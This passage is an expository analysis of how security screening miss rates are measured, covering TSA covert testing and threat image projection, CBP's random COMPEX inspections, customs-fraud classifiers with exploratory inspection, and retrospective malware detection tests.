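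Projection produces data quickly. If an officer views 200 bags an hour and the software adds a threat image to 1 in 50, the program collects 60 results in 15 hours of screening. Sixty covert tests of the same officer would take far longer, and the officer would probably start to recognise the testers.

Projection measures only how well the officer reads the image. Because there is no real threat in the bag, the test can't show whether the scanner would have produced a clear image of one or whether a search would have found it. Suppose the scanner shows a threat clearly 90 percent of the time, the officer recognises 80 percent of clear images, and a search finds 90 percent of the threats that officers recognise. The projection score would be 80 percent, but screening would stop only about 65 percent of threats. Projection may also bypass a novelty detector, if the software adds the weapon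 after the detector has processed the scan.

The score can also rise just because officers become familiar with the images. Suppose an officer detects 95 percent of the projected threats that have appeared before and 70 percent of new ones, and the software draws at random from a library of 1,000 images.

| Threats projected so far | Chance that the next is familiar | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
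| 0 | 0% | 70% |
| 1,000 | 63% | 86% |
| 3,000 | 95% | 94% |

The officer's score rises from 70 to 94 percent without any improvement on unfamiliar threats. An agency can check for this by keeping some images out of the library and scoring them separately the first time each officer sees them.

### Do people recognise unfamiliar threats?

Experiments suggest that this familiarity effect is real. For *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (2004), McCarley, Kramer and colleagues had volunteers look for knives in X-ray images of cluttered bags over five sessions. The volunteers got better and faster with practice. Eye tracking showed that they had become better at recognising a knife once they looked at it, but not at searching the image. Their performance dropped when the researchers introduced unfamiliar knives.

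*Specific-Token Effects in Screening Tasks* (2005), by Smith, Redford and colleagues, reports similar evidence. Participants who searched complex images for members of a category relied heavily on recognising particular objects they had already seen, and had more trouble with new members of the category.

Human screeners therefore have a milder version of the closed-set classifier's problem. It is milder because the skill in the knife experiment was only partly specific to the practised knives, and because a person can ask for a search when something looks odd, even without being able to name it. But both experiments used new examples of a known class. A volunteer who has trouble with a new knife when looking for knives would presumably have more trouble with a kind of threat nobody has mentioned.

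Varied training images should help, for the same reason varied stand-ins help a novelty detector. Regularly replacing the image library would also make the projection score a better measure of how officers handle new examples. The score wouldn't measure how they handle a new class of threat unless someone added that class to the library.

### What does a perfect score prove?

Suppose testers make 60 attempts and officers catch all of them. The miss rate m could still be above zero, since a line that misses a few threats will sometimes have a lucky run. The usual 95 percent upper bound is the value of m that solves

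(1 − m)ⁿ = 0.05

where n is the number of tests. For 60 tests, m is 4.9 percent. If the true miss rate were any higher, a perfect score would happen less than 5 percent of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of tests gives nearly the same answer.

| Tests, all detected | Upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 280 | 1.1% |
| 400 | 0.7% |

Inspection ran 280 tests of a single scenario in fiscal year 2016, which is enough to estimate a rate fairly precisely. Security Operations had 30 scenarios in fiscal year 2017, and GAO analysed about 12,000 of its tests from that year, an average of 400 per scenario.

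The formula assumes that the tests are independent and equally difficult. Even a perfect result in 60 tests of one shift at one airport reveals little about other shifts. If the 60 tests consist of 6 in each of 10 scenarios, the bound of about 5 percent applies to the average over all ten, and the bound for any single scenario is 39 percent. A line that missed 39 percent of threats in one scenario and none in the other nine would still get a perfect score about 5 percent of the time, and a concealer who knew which scenario was weak would use only that one.

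None of these bounds covers a scenario outside the test. Let c be the share of real threats that resemble the tested scenarios. If the miss rate for those is at most 5 percent and nothing is known about the rest, the overall miss rate could be as high as

0.05c + (1 − c) = 1 − 0.95c

That is 14.5 percent if c is 90 percent, and 52.5 percent if c is 50 percent. More tests of the same scenarios would shrink the 0.05 but wouldn't change c. No covert test can measure c, because it depends on what real concealers do.

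### When officers know it is a test

Security Operations has two sets of testers. Local teams of TSA staff and recruits test their own group of airports, and a headquarters team travels to run some of the same scenarios. If both work as intended, they should measure similar detection rates.

Local covert test results were trustworthy for checked baggage but not for the two kinds of checkpoint test. GAO found that checkpoint officers did worse against TSA's headquarters team than in local tests in each of three six-month periods from October 2016 to March 2018, and the gap exceeded TSA's own limit for trustworthy results. The rates are classified. An outside contractor had found the same pattern in 2015, and TSA concluded that its earlier local tests had probably made officers look better than they were.

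Officers passed every local test that GAO's auditors observed, but failed many of the headquarters ones. The auditors learned some of the reasons. At one airport, the official in charge of local testing routinely stood at the checkpoint during tests. At another, an officer told them that officers often recognised a test because the airport always used the same bag.

Recognising tests can lower the measured miss rate considerably. Suppose officers miss half of all threats when they don't suspect a test and none when they do. If they recognise 60 percent of local tests, the measured miss rate is 20 percent (0.4 × 50). Officers may recognise some headquarters tests as well, so the gap between the two teams' results probably understates the error. Checked baggage may be less affected because the officers who review its images don't meet the tester, though GAO doesn't give a reason.

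Covert tests can also lose their secrecy through outright leaks. Defense Daily describes a 2009 inspector general's report on a message broadcast over a TSA network that included descriptions of undercover testers. An official tried to recall the message within 14 minutes, but never told the inspector general that it had compromised the tests.

The way test items are built also affects the results. About 80 local teams built their own threat items from a written description, using some standard parts and some they bought themselves, so the same scenario could be easier at one airport than at another. A distinctive test bag raises the same doubt as the staged parcels in X-ray research, and testers could settle it the same way, by sending the bags through without a threat.

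The local results were the ones TSA reported each quarter to the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies' spending. TSA has since accepted that it needs more reliable figures for these reports. In October 2018 it told the office that it expected to have new measures by fiscal year 2020.

### The inspector general's tests

The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), TSA's parent department, runs separate tests. The best-known round took place in 2015. In *TSA*, Inspector General Roth (2015) told Congress that auditors with no special knowledge or training had run multiple tests at eight airports. He called the results "disappointing and troubling" and said they were consistent at every airport, with failures in technology, procedures and people. Roth (2016) added that the tests were meant to evaluate officers together with Automated Target Recognition,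 the software that marks suspicious areas on body scans. He gave no failure rate in either testimony because the results are classified.

The best-known figure comes from the press. ABC News reported in June 2015 that testers had got through in 67 of 70 attempts, and government officials confirmed the results to CNN, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *TSA administrator reassigned after screeners fail security tests*. Homeland Security Secretary Jeh Johnson did not confirm the number in a statement quoted in KPBS's *Head Of TSA Reassigned, After Tests Reveal Security Failures* (2015). Press accounts also mention "dozens" of airports instead of eight. The inspector general didn't finish the report until September, so the leaked count may not match the final one.

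If the figure of 67 misses in 70 tests is right, and the tests were independent and equally difficult, the 95 percent confidence interval for the miss rate runs from about 88 to 99 percent. Seventy tests are enough to show that something is badly wrong, though too few to show that a screening line is very good. The auditors' lack of training makes the result worse, since a concealer who had studied the checkpoint would presumably do at least as well. TSA had already seen similar results in its internal tests, according to Roth in Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

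The official record of the next round, DHS OIG's *Covert Testing of TSA's Screening Checkpoint Effectiveness* (2017), is even shorter. It reports vulnerabilities in officers' performance, equipment and procedures, and makes eight recommendations without describing them. In *TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports*, Kerley and Cook (2017) cite an unnamed source who told ABC News that checkpoint screening had failed more than half of the tests. The often-cited failure rate of 80 percent came from ABC's reporter, who asked the source whether that was the rate and was told, "You are in the ballpark."

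The same source called this an improvement on 2015. The failure rate may have fallen because screening improved or because the second round used easier scenarios, and nobody can tell which without the classified reports. Comparing two rounds requires at least some scenarios that appear in both, with the same items packed the same way.

European authorities publish little more. EU law requires national authorities to test passenger and baggage screening, and the European Commission also sends its own inspectors. In December 2014 the German newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* reported that Commission testers had got weapons or other dangerous items through Frankfurt airport in about half of their attempts.

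### What happens to the findings

Covert tests can lead to improvements in screening. In early 2016 Security Operations analysed test results from several programs and found that X-ray operators kept having trouble with certain categories of object. TSA changed how passengers unpack their carry-on bags to make the images clearer. Detection improved in a trial at many airports, and the change was in place nationwide by September 2018. GAO noted that the analysis was a one-off and that Security Operations did not routinely look for national patterns in its data.

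The formal route worked less well. TSA set up a process in 2015 to make sure that somebody dealt with each serious weakness. Inspection submitted nine vulnerabilities, and by September 2018 the process had not formally resolved any of them. TSA had closed one after two years because the office responsible had changed its policies separately. The other eight had been open for between four months and two and a half years, and one waited seven months for an office to take charge of it. GAO found that the process had no deadlines. Only three of the nine vulnerabilities concerned checkpoints or checked baggage, and TSA had introduced temporary measures for some.

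A more recent case stalled at an earlier stage. In July 2025 DHS began letting all passengers keep their shoes on at checkpoints. The inspector general's covert testers then found a problem serious enough for an urgent letter to the secretary, Kristi Noem, on 26 August. *A security warning, buried*, published by CBS News in March 2026, reports that investigators questioned whether the new policy had outpaced the technology's ability to detect threats. DHS classified a key finding as Top Secret and restricted it to 13 people, who did not include TSA's leaders, although TSA would have to fix the problem. The inspector general issued the final report on 1 November and had received no formal response by March.

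It isn't clear how much TSA's leaders knew. According to a letter in *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, from the Office of Senator Tammy Duckworth, TSA's acting head testified to having read the final report in November 2025 and agreeing with its recommendations. That version may have left out the restricted finding. The deadline for a response passed on 30 January 2026, and the recommendations were still "open and unresolved" in April, according to WTOP's *TSA’s “shoes-on” policy faces pushback from prominent Senate Democrat* (2026).

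DHS and TSA spokespeople dispute this in International Business Times UK's *Watchdog Claims Kristi Noem Ended Shoes-Off Rule Despite TSA Warning*. They call the report misleading, say the agencies have taken all the recommended steps, and cite more than 1,000 red-team tests, in which a group plays the attacker, as evidence that the policy is safe. Those tests rebut the inspector general's finding only if enough of them used the scenario in question and officers caught nearly all of those.

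The TSA's shoes-on policy has remained in place since Noem left. The new secretary, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing on 18 November 2026 that the policy had never put travellers at risk, according to *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’* (Price, 2026).

It is reasonable to keep a weakness secret when anyone could exploit it. But if the people who run the checkpoints aren't told about it either, the weakness stays in place, and someone trying to hide a threat could discover it independently.

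### Testing what nobody has thought of

Testers can only test for threats that someone has imagined, so how an agency chooses its scenarios affects what it can discover. TSA's Security Operations office relied mainly on professional judgement about which procedures officers tend to get wrong, informed by earlier results, unclassified news reports and requests from TSA's leaders. It did not consult TSA's risk assessment. The 2016 assessment contained 20 attack scenarios for TSA's faster lanes for low-risk passengers, but only one of the office's 30 test scenarios for 2017 used such a lane.

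The program's managers wanted covert tests to cover the full range of screening procedures. That makes sense for judging officers, but tests built around existing procedures will never include a threat that no procedure addresses.

Inspection's approach is better suited to finding new threats. Inspection works with intelligence agencies and designs scenarios around the items and methods that terrorists are currently thought to be developing. It generally avoids testing weaknesses that are already well documented. This saves effort, but it means that averaging its detection rates would not give a reliable estimate of how well screening works overall.

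Intelligence can add a threat to the list of imagined ones only when somebody has learned of a plot. Roth credits intelligence with stopping a 2006 plot against transatlantic flights and with finding bombs in air cargo in 2010 that screening could not have detected. But Roth also notes that 17 of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001 were unknown to the intelligence agencies. Someone who invents a new method alone may leave nothing for the agencies to find.

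Independent red teams can help because they don't share the agency's assumptions about how screening works. Using more than one team also gives a rough idea of how many weaknesses are still undiscovered. It is somewhat reassuring if a second team with a different background finds mostly the same weaknesses as the first, but if it finds mostly new ones, there are probably many more.

Another approach is to pay people to find errors, as Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost did in *Beat the Machine* (2015). They asked people for cases that a classifier would get wrong and paid more for worse errors. The highest rewards therefore went to cases where the classifier was confident but wrong, which a company would never think to check. People found more errors this way than standard methods did, and many of the errors belonged to whole areas that the classifier had missed, rather than being isolated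 cases.

This should transfer easily to malware detectors and to software that reads X-ray images, since each attempt takes little effort, whereas an attempt at a checkpoint needs a person, a prop and a cover story. If testers earn a reward for each miss, they will repeat the first trick that works, so an agency looking for unknown weaknesses should pay for each distinct weakness instead. Because testers hunt for failures, the share of their attempts that succeed isn't an estimate of the miss rate.

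Finding weaknesses also takes fewer tests than measuring them. Sixty attempts are barely enough to show that a line handles one scenario well, but a few are enough to expose a scenario it handles badly. If the line misses 60 percent of threats in some scenario, five attempts have a 99 percent chance of at least one miss. At a miss rate of 20 percent, the chance is still 67 percent. With 300 tests, an agency could confirm good performance in five scenarios or try sixty scenarios five times each. At five attempts each, the 12,000 tests in fiscal year 2017 would have covered 2,400 scenarios instead of 30. Nobody could write that many useful scenarios, and some of the repetition served to check individual airports and officers, but moving a tenth of the tests to new scenarios would have allowed 240 of them.

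## What does random inspection find that targeted inspection cannot?

Random inspection means fully examining items chosen by chance, regardless of how the classifier rated them. If officers search vehicles that the classifier would have let through, every violation they find is one it would have missed. As long as those vehicles are chosen at random, the share with a violation also estimates the share among all the vehicles that nobody searched. Records of targeted inspections can't provide that estimate because they cover only items that somebody already suspected.

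The calculation scales the sample up to the whole:

estimated misses = N × k/n

where N is the number of untargeted vehicles, n the number searched at random and k the number of those with a violation. The interception rate is the number of violations caught by targeting, divided by that number plus the estimated misses.

Suppose targeting catches 300 violations at a border crossing in a year and lets 1,000,000 vehicles through. Officers search a random 10,000 of those vehicles and find 5 violations, or 1 in 2,000. That implies targeting missed about 500 violations among the million vehicles, so it intercepted 300 of about 800, or roughly 37.5 percent.

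Random searches can also reveal methods of concealment that the classifier never flags. If 100 of the 500 violators use such a method, a 1 percent sample has a 63 percent chance of catching at least one. The chance is 98 percent if 400 use it, but 18 percent if only 20 do. A single labelled example can be very useful, as the X-ray results with one image per category showed.

### How much can five finds prove?

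If officers repeated the exercise with another random sample, they might find 3 violations, or 8. The 95 percent interval for a count of 5 runs from about 1.6 to 11.7, so the number of misses could be from 160 to 1,170 and the interception rate from 20 to 65 percent. The precision of these estimates depends mainly on the number of violations found, not the number of searches.

| Random searches | Expected finds | 95% interval for the interception rate |
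|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | 20–65% |
| 50,000 | 25 | 29–48% |
| 200,000 | 100 | 33–42% |

Small counts are also a poor guide to trends. If officers find 5 violations one year and 10 the next, smuggling may not have increased. Even if the smuggling rate stayed the same, two counts that add up to 15 would differ by at least 5 about 30 percent of the time.

The interval accounts only for chance, and the calculation is correct only if officers find every violation in the vehicles they search. If they overlook half of the violations in the random sample, the 5 finds imply 10 violations in the sample and 1,000 among the million vehicles, and the interception rate falls to 23 percent. If they also overlook half of the violations in targeted vehicles, another 300 got through after a search, and the rate is 300/1,600, or 19 percent. A larger sample wouldn't correct either error.

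Careless random searches make the agency look better, since a team that found nothing in them would report an interception rate of 100 percent. An agency that judges managers by this rate therefore needs a separate check on how thorough the searches are, such as hiding test items in some of the selected vehicles.

### COMPEX

GAO's *Land Ports of Entry* (2019) describes how CBP applied this method to real traffic in its Compliance Examination program, COMPEX. A computer randomly selected vehicles that officers had already cleared to enter the United States, and officers then gave each one a secondary inspection with a standard set of checks. CBP estimated the total number of major violations by multiplying the violation rate in the sample by the number of travellers officers had not referred for secondary inspection, then adding the violations officers had caught in the normal way. Major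 violations include drug and terrorism-related arrests, seizures of prohibited weapons, and some agricultural and immigration offences.

The program covered all crossings for private vehicles and 19 airports, according to DHS's *Border Security Metrics Report* (2025). DHS considers truly random selection more likely at the vehicle crossings, where automated systems make the choice, than at airports, which don't have such systems yet. But it thinks airport customs searches are more likely to find everything, because officers search all of a selected traveller's baggage. The estimates assume that neither the random audits nor the ordinary secondary inspections miss anything. In the example, dropping that assumption cut the interception rate from 37.5 to 19 percent.

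CBP published a different figure, the compliance rate, which is the estimated share of private vehicles whose passengers obey all the laws and rules. It was above 99 percent in every fiscal year from 2015 to 2018, against a target of 99.5 percent. The rate is of very little use for judging screening, because in the example it would be about 99.9 percent whether officers caught all 800 violations or none.

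DHS treats the interception rate as sensitive, so GAO left it out of the public version of its audit. GAO did report that CBP's target was lower than the rate it achieved in each of those four years. Officials had set the target after changing the program's methods in 2015, and had not reviewed it since because the measure was internal. DHS agreed to set a new target for fiscal year 2020 based on the previous three years. GAO was right that a target below current performance gives nobody a reason to improve. But a higher target could also do harm if the easiest way to meet it is to search the random sample less carefully.

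GAO also says that the national compliance estimates have effectively no sampling error because the sample is so large. DHS says that the sample and the number of positive findings are too small to estimate how many people enter unlawfully through the ports. Both can be true, as in the example, where 10,000 searches put the compliance rate of untargeted vehicles between 99.88 and 99.98 percent, but the interception rate could be 20 or 65 percent. DHS cites a 2017 review that recommended a larger sample, but CBP says it can't inspect more vehicles without holding up legitimate travel.

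A single detection rate for all major violations can hide a serious weakness. Suppose the 300 violations caught are 270 immigration offences and 30 drug offences, and the 500 missed are 100 immigration offences and 400 drug offences. The overall rate is still 37.5 percent, but the rate for drug offences is only 7 percent. Splitting the results by offence would reveal this only if the random sample contained enough finds of each kind, and five finds in total are too few.

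CBP suspended COMPEX at land crossings on 21 March 2020, when the pandemic had sharply reduced travel. In February 2024 it was still suspended while CBP reviewed its methods. Officials later told GAO that the program would not operate in fiscal year 2026 and that they didn't know when it would resume, according to GAO's *Department of Homeland Security* (2026).

As a result, DHS has no estimate of undetected major infractions for 2021 or 2022. In 2022, officers made 163,000 seizures based on major infractions, 128 percent more than the average for 2013 to 2019. Officers may have been catching a larger share of violators, or there may have been many more violators to catch. COMPEX could have helped to show which explanation was right.

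DHS told Congress in its border security report for fiscal year 2017 that it had no method for estimating the infractions it missed. GAO found that COMPEX was already producing such estimates, but that the office compiling the report didn't know they applied.

DHS compares cocaine seizures at ports of entry with an intelligence estimate of the total amount available to enter the country. In 2022, seizures were 2.2 percent of that estimate. The total includes cocaine arriving by every route, and nobody has estimated how much crosses at land ports, so this isn't an interception rate for the ports. The percentage can also change when the estimate does, even if screening stays the same.

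### Cargo scanners

CBP considered extending COMPEX to commercial vehicles but decided that it would hold up trade too much. Officials told GAO that these vehicles take longer to inspect and that violations are less common in them, so a useful sample would have to be large. Because these effects multiply, finding the same number of violations would take 50 times as many staff hours if violations were a tenth as common and searches took five times as long.

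The performance measures for CBP's large scanners don't fill this gap. In 2015 CBP set three key requirements for them. The scanners should be available 95 percent of the time on average, CBP should inspect all designated high-risk commercial vehicles and containerised cargo, and it should keep inspecting all targeted containers, cargo and mail. Only the first has a clear definition and published results. Benedict reports that in fiscal year 2024 average availability was 90 percent, and just over half of the scanners met the target.

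GAO's *Land Port Inspections* (2025) found that CBP had never clearly defined "high risk" for the second requirement. According to Benedict, CBP officials said they hadn't reported data on the second or third requirement because they were unsure how the agency had meant to define or measure either. CBP agreed to define all three requirements and report the results, but GAO reported in June 2026 that CBP had not yet done so.

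Clear definitions would help CBP manage the scanners, but none of the three requirements measures how much contraband CBP misses. A port could keep its scanners running and scan every high-risk truck while officers overlooked half of the contraband in the images. The two inspection requirements also cover only cargo that CBP has already singled out, so contraband in a container with ordinary-looking paperwork doesn't affect either figure.

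According to GAO, CBP assessed or scanned 97.9 percent of the cargo it had identified as potentially high-risk in fiscal year 2018. DHS says the available data don't show which seaport containers were scanned and which were only reviewed or assessed. The 97.9 percent figure therefore doesn't mean that nearly all high-risk containers were scanned.

If COMPEX is too disruptive for cargo, CBP could start with a narrower check, such as hand-searching a small random sample of trucks whose scans officers have just cleared. This would measure what scanning misses, though not how much crosses the border in unscanned trucks. Each find would also provide an image of a threat that an officer had failed to recognise, and the training data lack such images.

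### Can random inspections pay for themselves?

Random searches of ordinary traffic take time that officers could spend on suspicious items. But experiments on customs fraud suggest that these searches can be worthwhile, because what officers learn from unfamiliar items improves later targeting.

*Active Learning for Human-in-the-Loop Customs Inspection* (Kim, Mai and colleagues, 2020) used records of about 6.5 million items imported into three African countries, labelled M, N and T. Officers had inspected nearly all the items, so the researchers knew the correct label even for those a simulated system would have passed. The simulation started with a month of data and reduced the inspection rate from 100 to 10 percent over several weeks. After that, a program chose 10 percent of each week's items for inspection, added the results to its training data and retrained. Most customs offices inspect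 even less, perhaps 1 to 5 percent.

One strategy inspected only the items that DATE, a neural network for detecting customs fraud, rated most suspicious. The others used DATE for 90 percent of inspections and used the remaining 10 percent, or 1 percent of all imports, for exploration. The table shows the extra tax revenue as a share of the maximum that the same number of inspections could have recovered.

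| Strategy | Country M | Country N | Country T |
|---|---|---|---|
| DATE only | 59.6% | 83.2% | 15.6% |
| 90% DATE, 10% random items | 61.5% | 84.0% | 56.7% |
| 90% DATE, 10% uncertain items (best method) | 61.8% | 84.6% | 57.7% |

In countries M and N, exploration made little difference to revenue but did not reduce it. In country T, it more than tripled revenue. Trade patterns there changed a lot. For one type of product, a country that had not been a leading source in 2015 was supplying most of the imports a few years later. DATE kept selecting the kinds of imports it already rated as suspicious, so its inspections provided little data about the change.

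In country T, each strategy inspected 410,949 items. DATE alone found about 48,000 frauds. Only 12 percent of the items it chose were fraudulent, not much better than the 8 percent among all imports. The mixed strategy found about 115,000 frauds, of which only about 2,400, or 2 percent, came from exploratory inspections. DATE found the rest, using what it had learned from exploration.

In a simulation by Kim and colleagues, one importer made 59 transactions between January 2015 and August 2017, eight of them fraudulent, without being inspected. An exploratory inspection then found a fraud, and the targeting model, DATE, caught several later ones. With DATE alone, the system inspected goods from 1,392 importers over the whole simulation, while the exploratory inspections covered 8,744.

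These results may not transfer directly to a working border. The importers in the data couldn't react to the simulated inspections. If a country cut its inspection rate from nearly 100 to 10 percent, more people would presumably attempt fraud. Exploration can also take time to improve results. On an artificial dataset covering one year, DATE alone recovered 30.3 percent of the possible revenue, while the mixed strategies recovered about 29 percent.

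### How to choose uncertain items

The most elaborate exploration method estimates how much DATE would change if an officer supplied an item's true label. For an item with a predicted fraud probability ŷ and a list of features z, the program guesses the likelier label ĉ (1 for fraud, 0 for honest) and computes

g = S × (ŷ − ĉ) × z, where S = (1 − 1.8 × |ŷ − 0.5|) × log(r + ε)

Here r is the predicted extra revenue and ε is a small constant. The factor S favours items that could bring in a lot of money and items whose fraud probability is close to 50 percent. The program then picks items one at a time, favouring items whose g is far from the g values of those already chosen. This stops it from using all its inspections on near-identical shipments.

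As a safeguard, another version of Kim and colleagues' program chooses exploratory items at random instead if DATE has recently performed badly. This also makes the system harder for importers to exploit.

The best share of inspections to devote to exploration varies widely. After 120 weeks, it was 1 percent in country M and 30 percent in country T. Mai, Hoang and colleagues therefore developed ADAPT, a method that adjusts the share over time, in *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* (2021). They tested it on data from four African countries, with an inspection rate of 2 percent in country M and 10 percent in the others.

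ADAPT first scores how much the incoming declarations differ from those of the previous four weeks, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score is a rough guide to how much exploration is necessary, so ADAPT selects an exploration share within 25 percentage points of it. If the score is 0.4, the share can be anywhere from 15 to 65 percent. The selection is partly random but favours shares that led to a higher proportion of correct selections in the past. Mai and colleagues report that each country needed a different amount of exploration and that ADAPT gradually found a suitable one.

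The drift score uses only the declarations, so it won't rise if smugglers change how they hide goods but not what they declare. If the score is below 0.25, ADAPT can set the share of random inspections to zero, leaving no random sample from which to estimate what targeted inspection misses. An agency that wants that estimate should set a minimum share for random inspections.

### Why uncertain items can't measure misses

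Inspecting items with uncertain classifier scores usually finds more violations than inspecting items at random, but the number found can't simply be scaled up to estimate the total in all traffic. In the earlier example, a million untargeted vehicles contained 500 violations. Suppose the classifier's scores are uncertain for 20,000 of those vehicles, which contain 100 of the violations, and it rates the other 980,000 as harmless with high confidence. The remaining 400 violations are then among the vehicles rated harmless.

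If officers spend all 10,000 searches on uncertain vehicles, they will find about 50 violations. Applying that rate to all million vehicles gives an estimate of 5,000 misses, which is ten times too many. Applying it only to the uncertain vehicles gives 100, which leaves out the 400 violations in vehicles the classifier was confident about. Confident misses like these are likely to matter most when the threat is new. The unfamiliar device in the first example had a threat probability of 2.4 percent. Under the formula above, its g would be about 140 times smaller than that of an otherwise similar item at 50 percent, so the program would hardly ever select it for inspection.

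A compromise is to search some vehicles at random from both the uncertain group and the group confidently judged harmless. Officers would then need to record every vehicle's chance of selection and count each violation as one divided by that chance. With 5,000 searches in each group, the chance is 1 in 4 for an uncertain vehicle and 1 in 196 for one judged harmless, so a violation counts as 4 in the first group and 196 in the second.

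| Where the 10,000 searches go | Expected finds | Average estimate of misses | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All vehicles, at random | 5 | 500 | 220 |
| Half to each group | 27 | 500 | 280 |

The split finds five times as many violations but gives a slightly less precise estimate. Only about two of the 27 violations found are in vehicles that the classifier was confident about, and each of these violations represents 196 in the estimate.

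For customs fraud, random exploration looks better than choosing uncertain items, because it recovered almost as much revenue in the mixed strategy and the same inspections can both improve the classifier and measure its misses. In country T, a random 1 percent of imports would be about 8,300 items a year. If 6 percent of those were fraudulent, officers would find about 500 frauds, enough to estimate the total number of misses to within about 9 percent. But random inspections are useful only as a supplement to targeting, since a system that chose all its inspections at random in country T recovered just 11 percent of the possible revenue.

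### When the threat is too rare to sample

Bombs are so rare that random searches can't measure how many get through. Suppose 1 in 10 million bags contains a bomb that the scanner would pass. A random search of 10,000 bags has a 0.1 percent chance of finding one. If officers find none, the 95 percent upper bound is about 3 in 10,000, or 300 bombs per million bags, so the search rules out only rates that were already implausible. To show that the true rate is below 1 in 10 million, officers would have to search 30 million bags without finding a bomb. At ten minutes a bag, that would take 5 million staff hours.

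Finding one bomb wouldn't help much with the estimate either. The 95 percent interval for a count of 1 runs from 0.025 to 5.6, so the highest plausible number of bombs would be about 220 times the lowest. The find would still be very valuable, because investigators could examine the device and work out how it got past the scanner.

An agency can still use simulated threats to estimate how often it would catch a bomb of a given kind, if it runs enough tests. GAO counted only seven covert tests of radiation detection at US land ports from fiscal year 2013 to 2018. Even if officers had passed all seven, the true miss rate could have been as high as 35 percent.

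Random searches can provide indirect evidence about rarer threats by finding more common contraband. If they show that scanners often miss drugs in a particular type of hiding place, scanners might also miss a bomb hidden there. The comparison is imperfect because explosives and drugs can look different on a scan, and an attacker may not use the same methods as a drug smuggler. But it can reveal a weakness before someone uses it in an attack.

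## How are missed threats counted after the fact?

Investigators sometimes recognise a threat long after it passed screening. They may rescan a stored file with newer software, test an old detector on threats that appeared later, or trace an attack back to the check that should have stopped it. Each method adds to the number of known misses, but the true number may be higher. Estimating the rest requires assumptions about threats that nobody has found.

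### Scanning old files again

For the EMBER2024 dataset, Joyce and colleagues collected each file's VirusTotal results within 24 hours of its first upload and again at least 90 days later. They used the two sets of results to identify malicious files that every antivirus product had initially missed.

Ninety days may be too short a wait. *Mitigating the Impact of Malware Evolution on API Sequence-based Windows Malware Detector* (2024) cites earlier research in which malware labels took about a year to stabilise. The count also depends on the labelling rule. In that paper, a file counts as malicious if at least 10 products flag it, while Joyce and colleagues required five unrelated products. A file that seven unrelated products eventually flag would therefore count as an early miss under Joyce and colleagues' rule but not under the 10-product rule.

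Rescanning also can't reveal a threat that every product still misses. *AndroTruth* (2025) describes a set of Android malware drawn from experts' technical reports, so its labels don't depend on antivirus products. More than 42 products flagged even the hardest samples of one family, Cookiethief, but none flagged some samples of another, Gigabud.

An agency could rescan stored X-ray images in the same way, but it would have trouble confirming the results because the bags are gone. Suppose it runs new software on a million stored images, 50 of which show a missed threat. If the software detects 80 percent of threats and falsely flags 1 percent of harmless bags, it will flag 40 threats and about 10,000 harmless bags. The agency couldn't reliably estimate the number of threats by subtracting the expected number of false alarms, because chance alone makes the number of false alarms vary by about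 100 in either direction.

### Testing a frozen product

A retrospective test measures how well an antivirus product, frozen on a certain date, detects malware that appeared later. For its *Retrospective / Proactive Test 2015* (2016), the testing company AV-Comparatives froze 12 products on 3 March 2015 and collected 1,463 malicious files that first appeared shortly afterwards. The testers scanned each file with the products offline. If a product didn't detect a file, they ran the file to see whether the product would block its behaviour.

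The table shows five of the products. The false alarms come from a separate test on harmless files.

| Product | Blocked | Left to the user | Not stopped | Protection rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bitdefender | 1,448 | 0 | 15 | 99% | 9 |
| ESET | 1,253 | 0 | 210 | 86% | 1 |
| Emsisoft | 777 | 667 | 19 | 76% | 16 |
| Avast | 985 | 0 | 478 | 67% | 77 |
| ThreatTrack | 682 | 0 | 781 | 47% | 50 |

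Avast and ThreatTrack had the most false alarms of the 12 products but low protection rates, so the products that caught the most new malware didn't do so simply by flagging more files. AV-Comparatives gave half credit when a product asked the user what to do. Emsisoft would have stopped 99 percent of the files if users always made the right choice, and 53 percent if they always made the wrong one.

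Antivirus companies object that such tests unfairly exclude their cloud services. AV-Comparatives calls this a marketing excuse, because most cloud services still rely on lists of known malware, and some cloud-dependent products took weeks to detect every file in the test even with the cloud available. The testers also worked offline because the cloud services would have learned about most of the files before the test was over. But the companies' objection has some merit, since a cloud classifier eventually blocked Bad Rabbit and an offline test would not have counted that. It would be fairer to freeze the cloud service too, but only the company could do that.

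The test covers widespread malware, so it probably overstates protection against a program written for a single victim. The newest test on AV-Comparatives' list of *Heuristic / Behavioural Tests* is from 2015, so the series provides no figures for current products.

### Working back from an incident

After a break-in, investigators can often work out from a company's records when the intruder arrived and which defences failed. The time between the intrusion and its discovery is called dwell time. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), which draws on the security firm's worldwide investigations, reports a median dwell time of 14 days in 2025, up from 11 in the previous reporting period. Mandiant attributes the rise to intruders who stayed hidden for longer, often in devices at the edge of a network that lack the usual monitoring.

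Median dwell time can rise even when detection improves, because it covers only discovered intrusions. Suppose a company finds five intrusions, 2, 5, 11, 30 and 60 days after they began. The median is 11 days. If better monitoring then uncovers two more that began 300 days earlier, the median rises to 30 days, although the company now knows about more of its misses.

In the air-cargo plot of October 2010, two parcels containing bombs left Yemen by air. Authorities found one in Dubai and the other at East Midlands Airport in England. Routine screening had missed the bombs, and police at East Midlands also found nothing when they first examined their parcel, even though an intelligence tip had identified which parcels to look for.

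Two known misses don't give a miss rate, since nobody knows how many similar parcels were sent. Tracing also works only if investigators can connect the item to a screening record. A parcel has a tracking number, so an agency that stores its scans can look up the image and check whether the threat was visible. Police usually can't connect drugs they find in a house to a screening record.

### How long does an update take?

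Even after somebody recognises a new threat, detectors already in use will miss it until they are updated. Microsoft's cloud service took 14 minutes to start blocking Bad Rabbit, but airport machines can take years to start detecting a new explosive.

According to GAO's *TSA Has Enhanced Its Explosives Detection Requirements for Checked Baggage* (2011), TSA revised its 1998 requirements for checked-baggage scanners in November 2005 but didn't begin to deploy scanners that met the new ones until 2009. In January 2011, some scanners still operated at the 1998 level, including some that had the necessary software but on which TSA hadn't switched it on.

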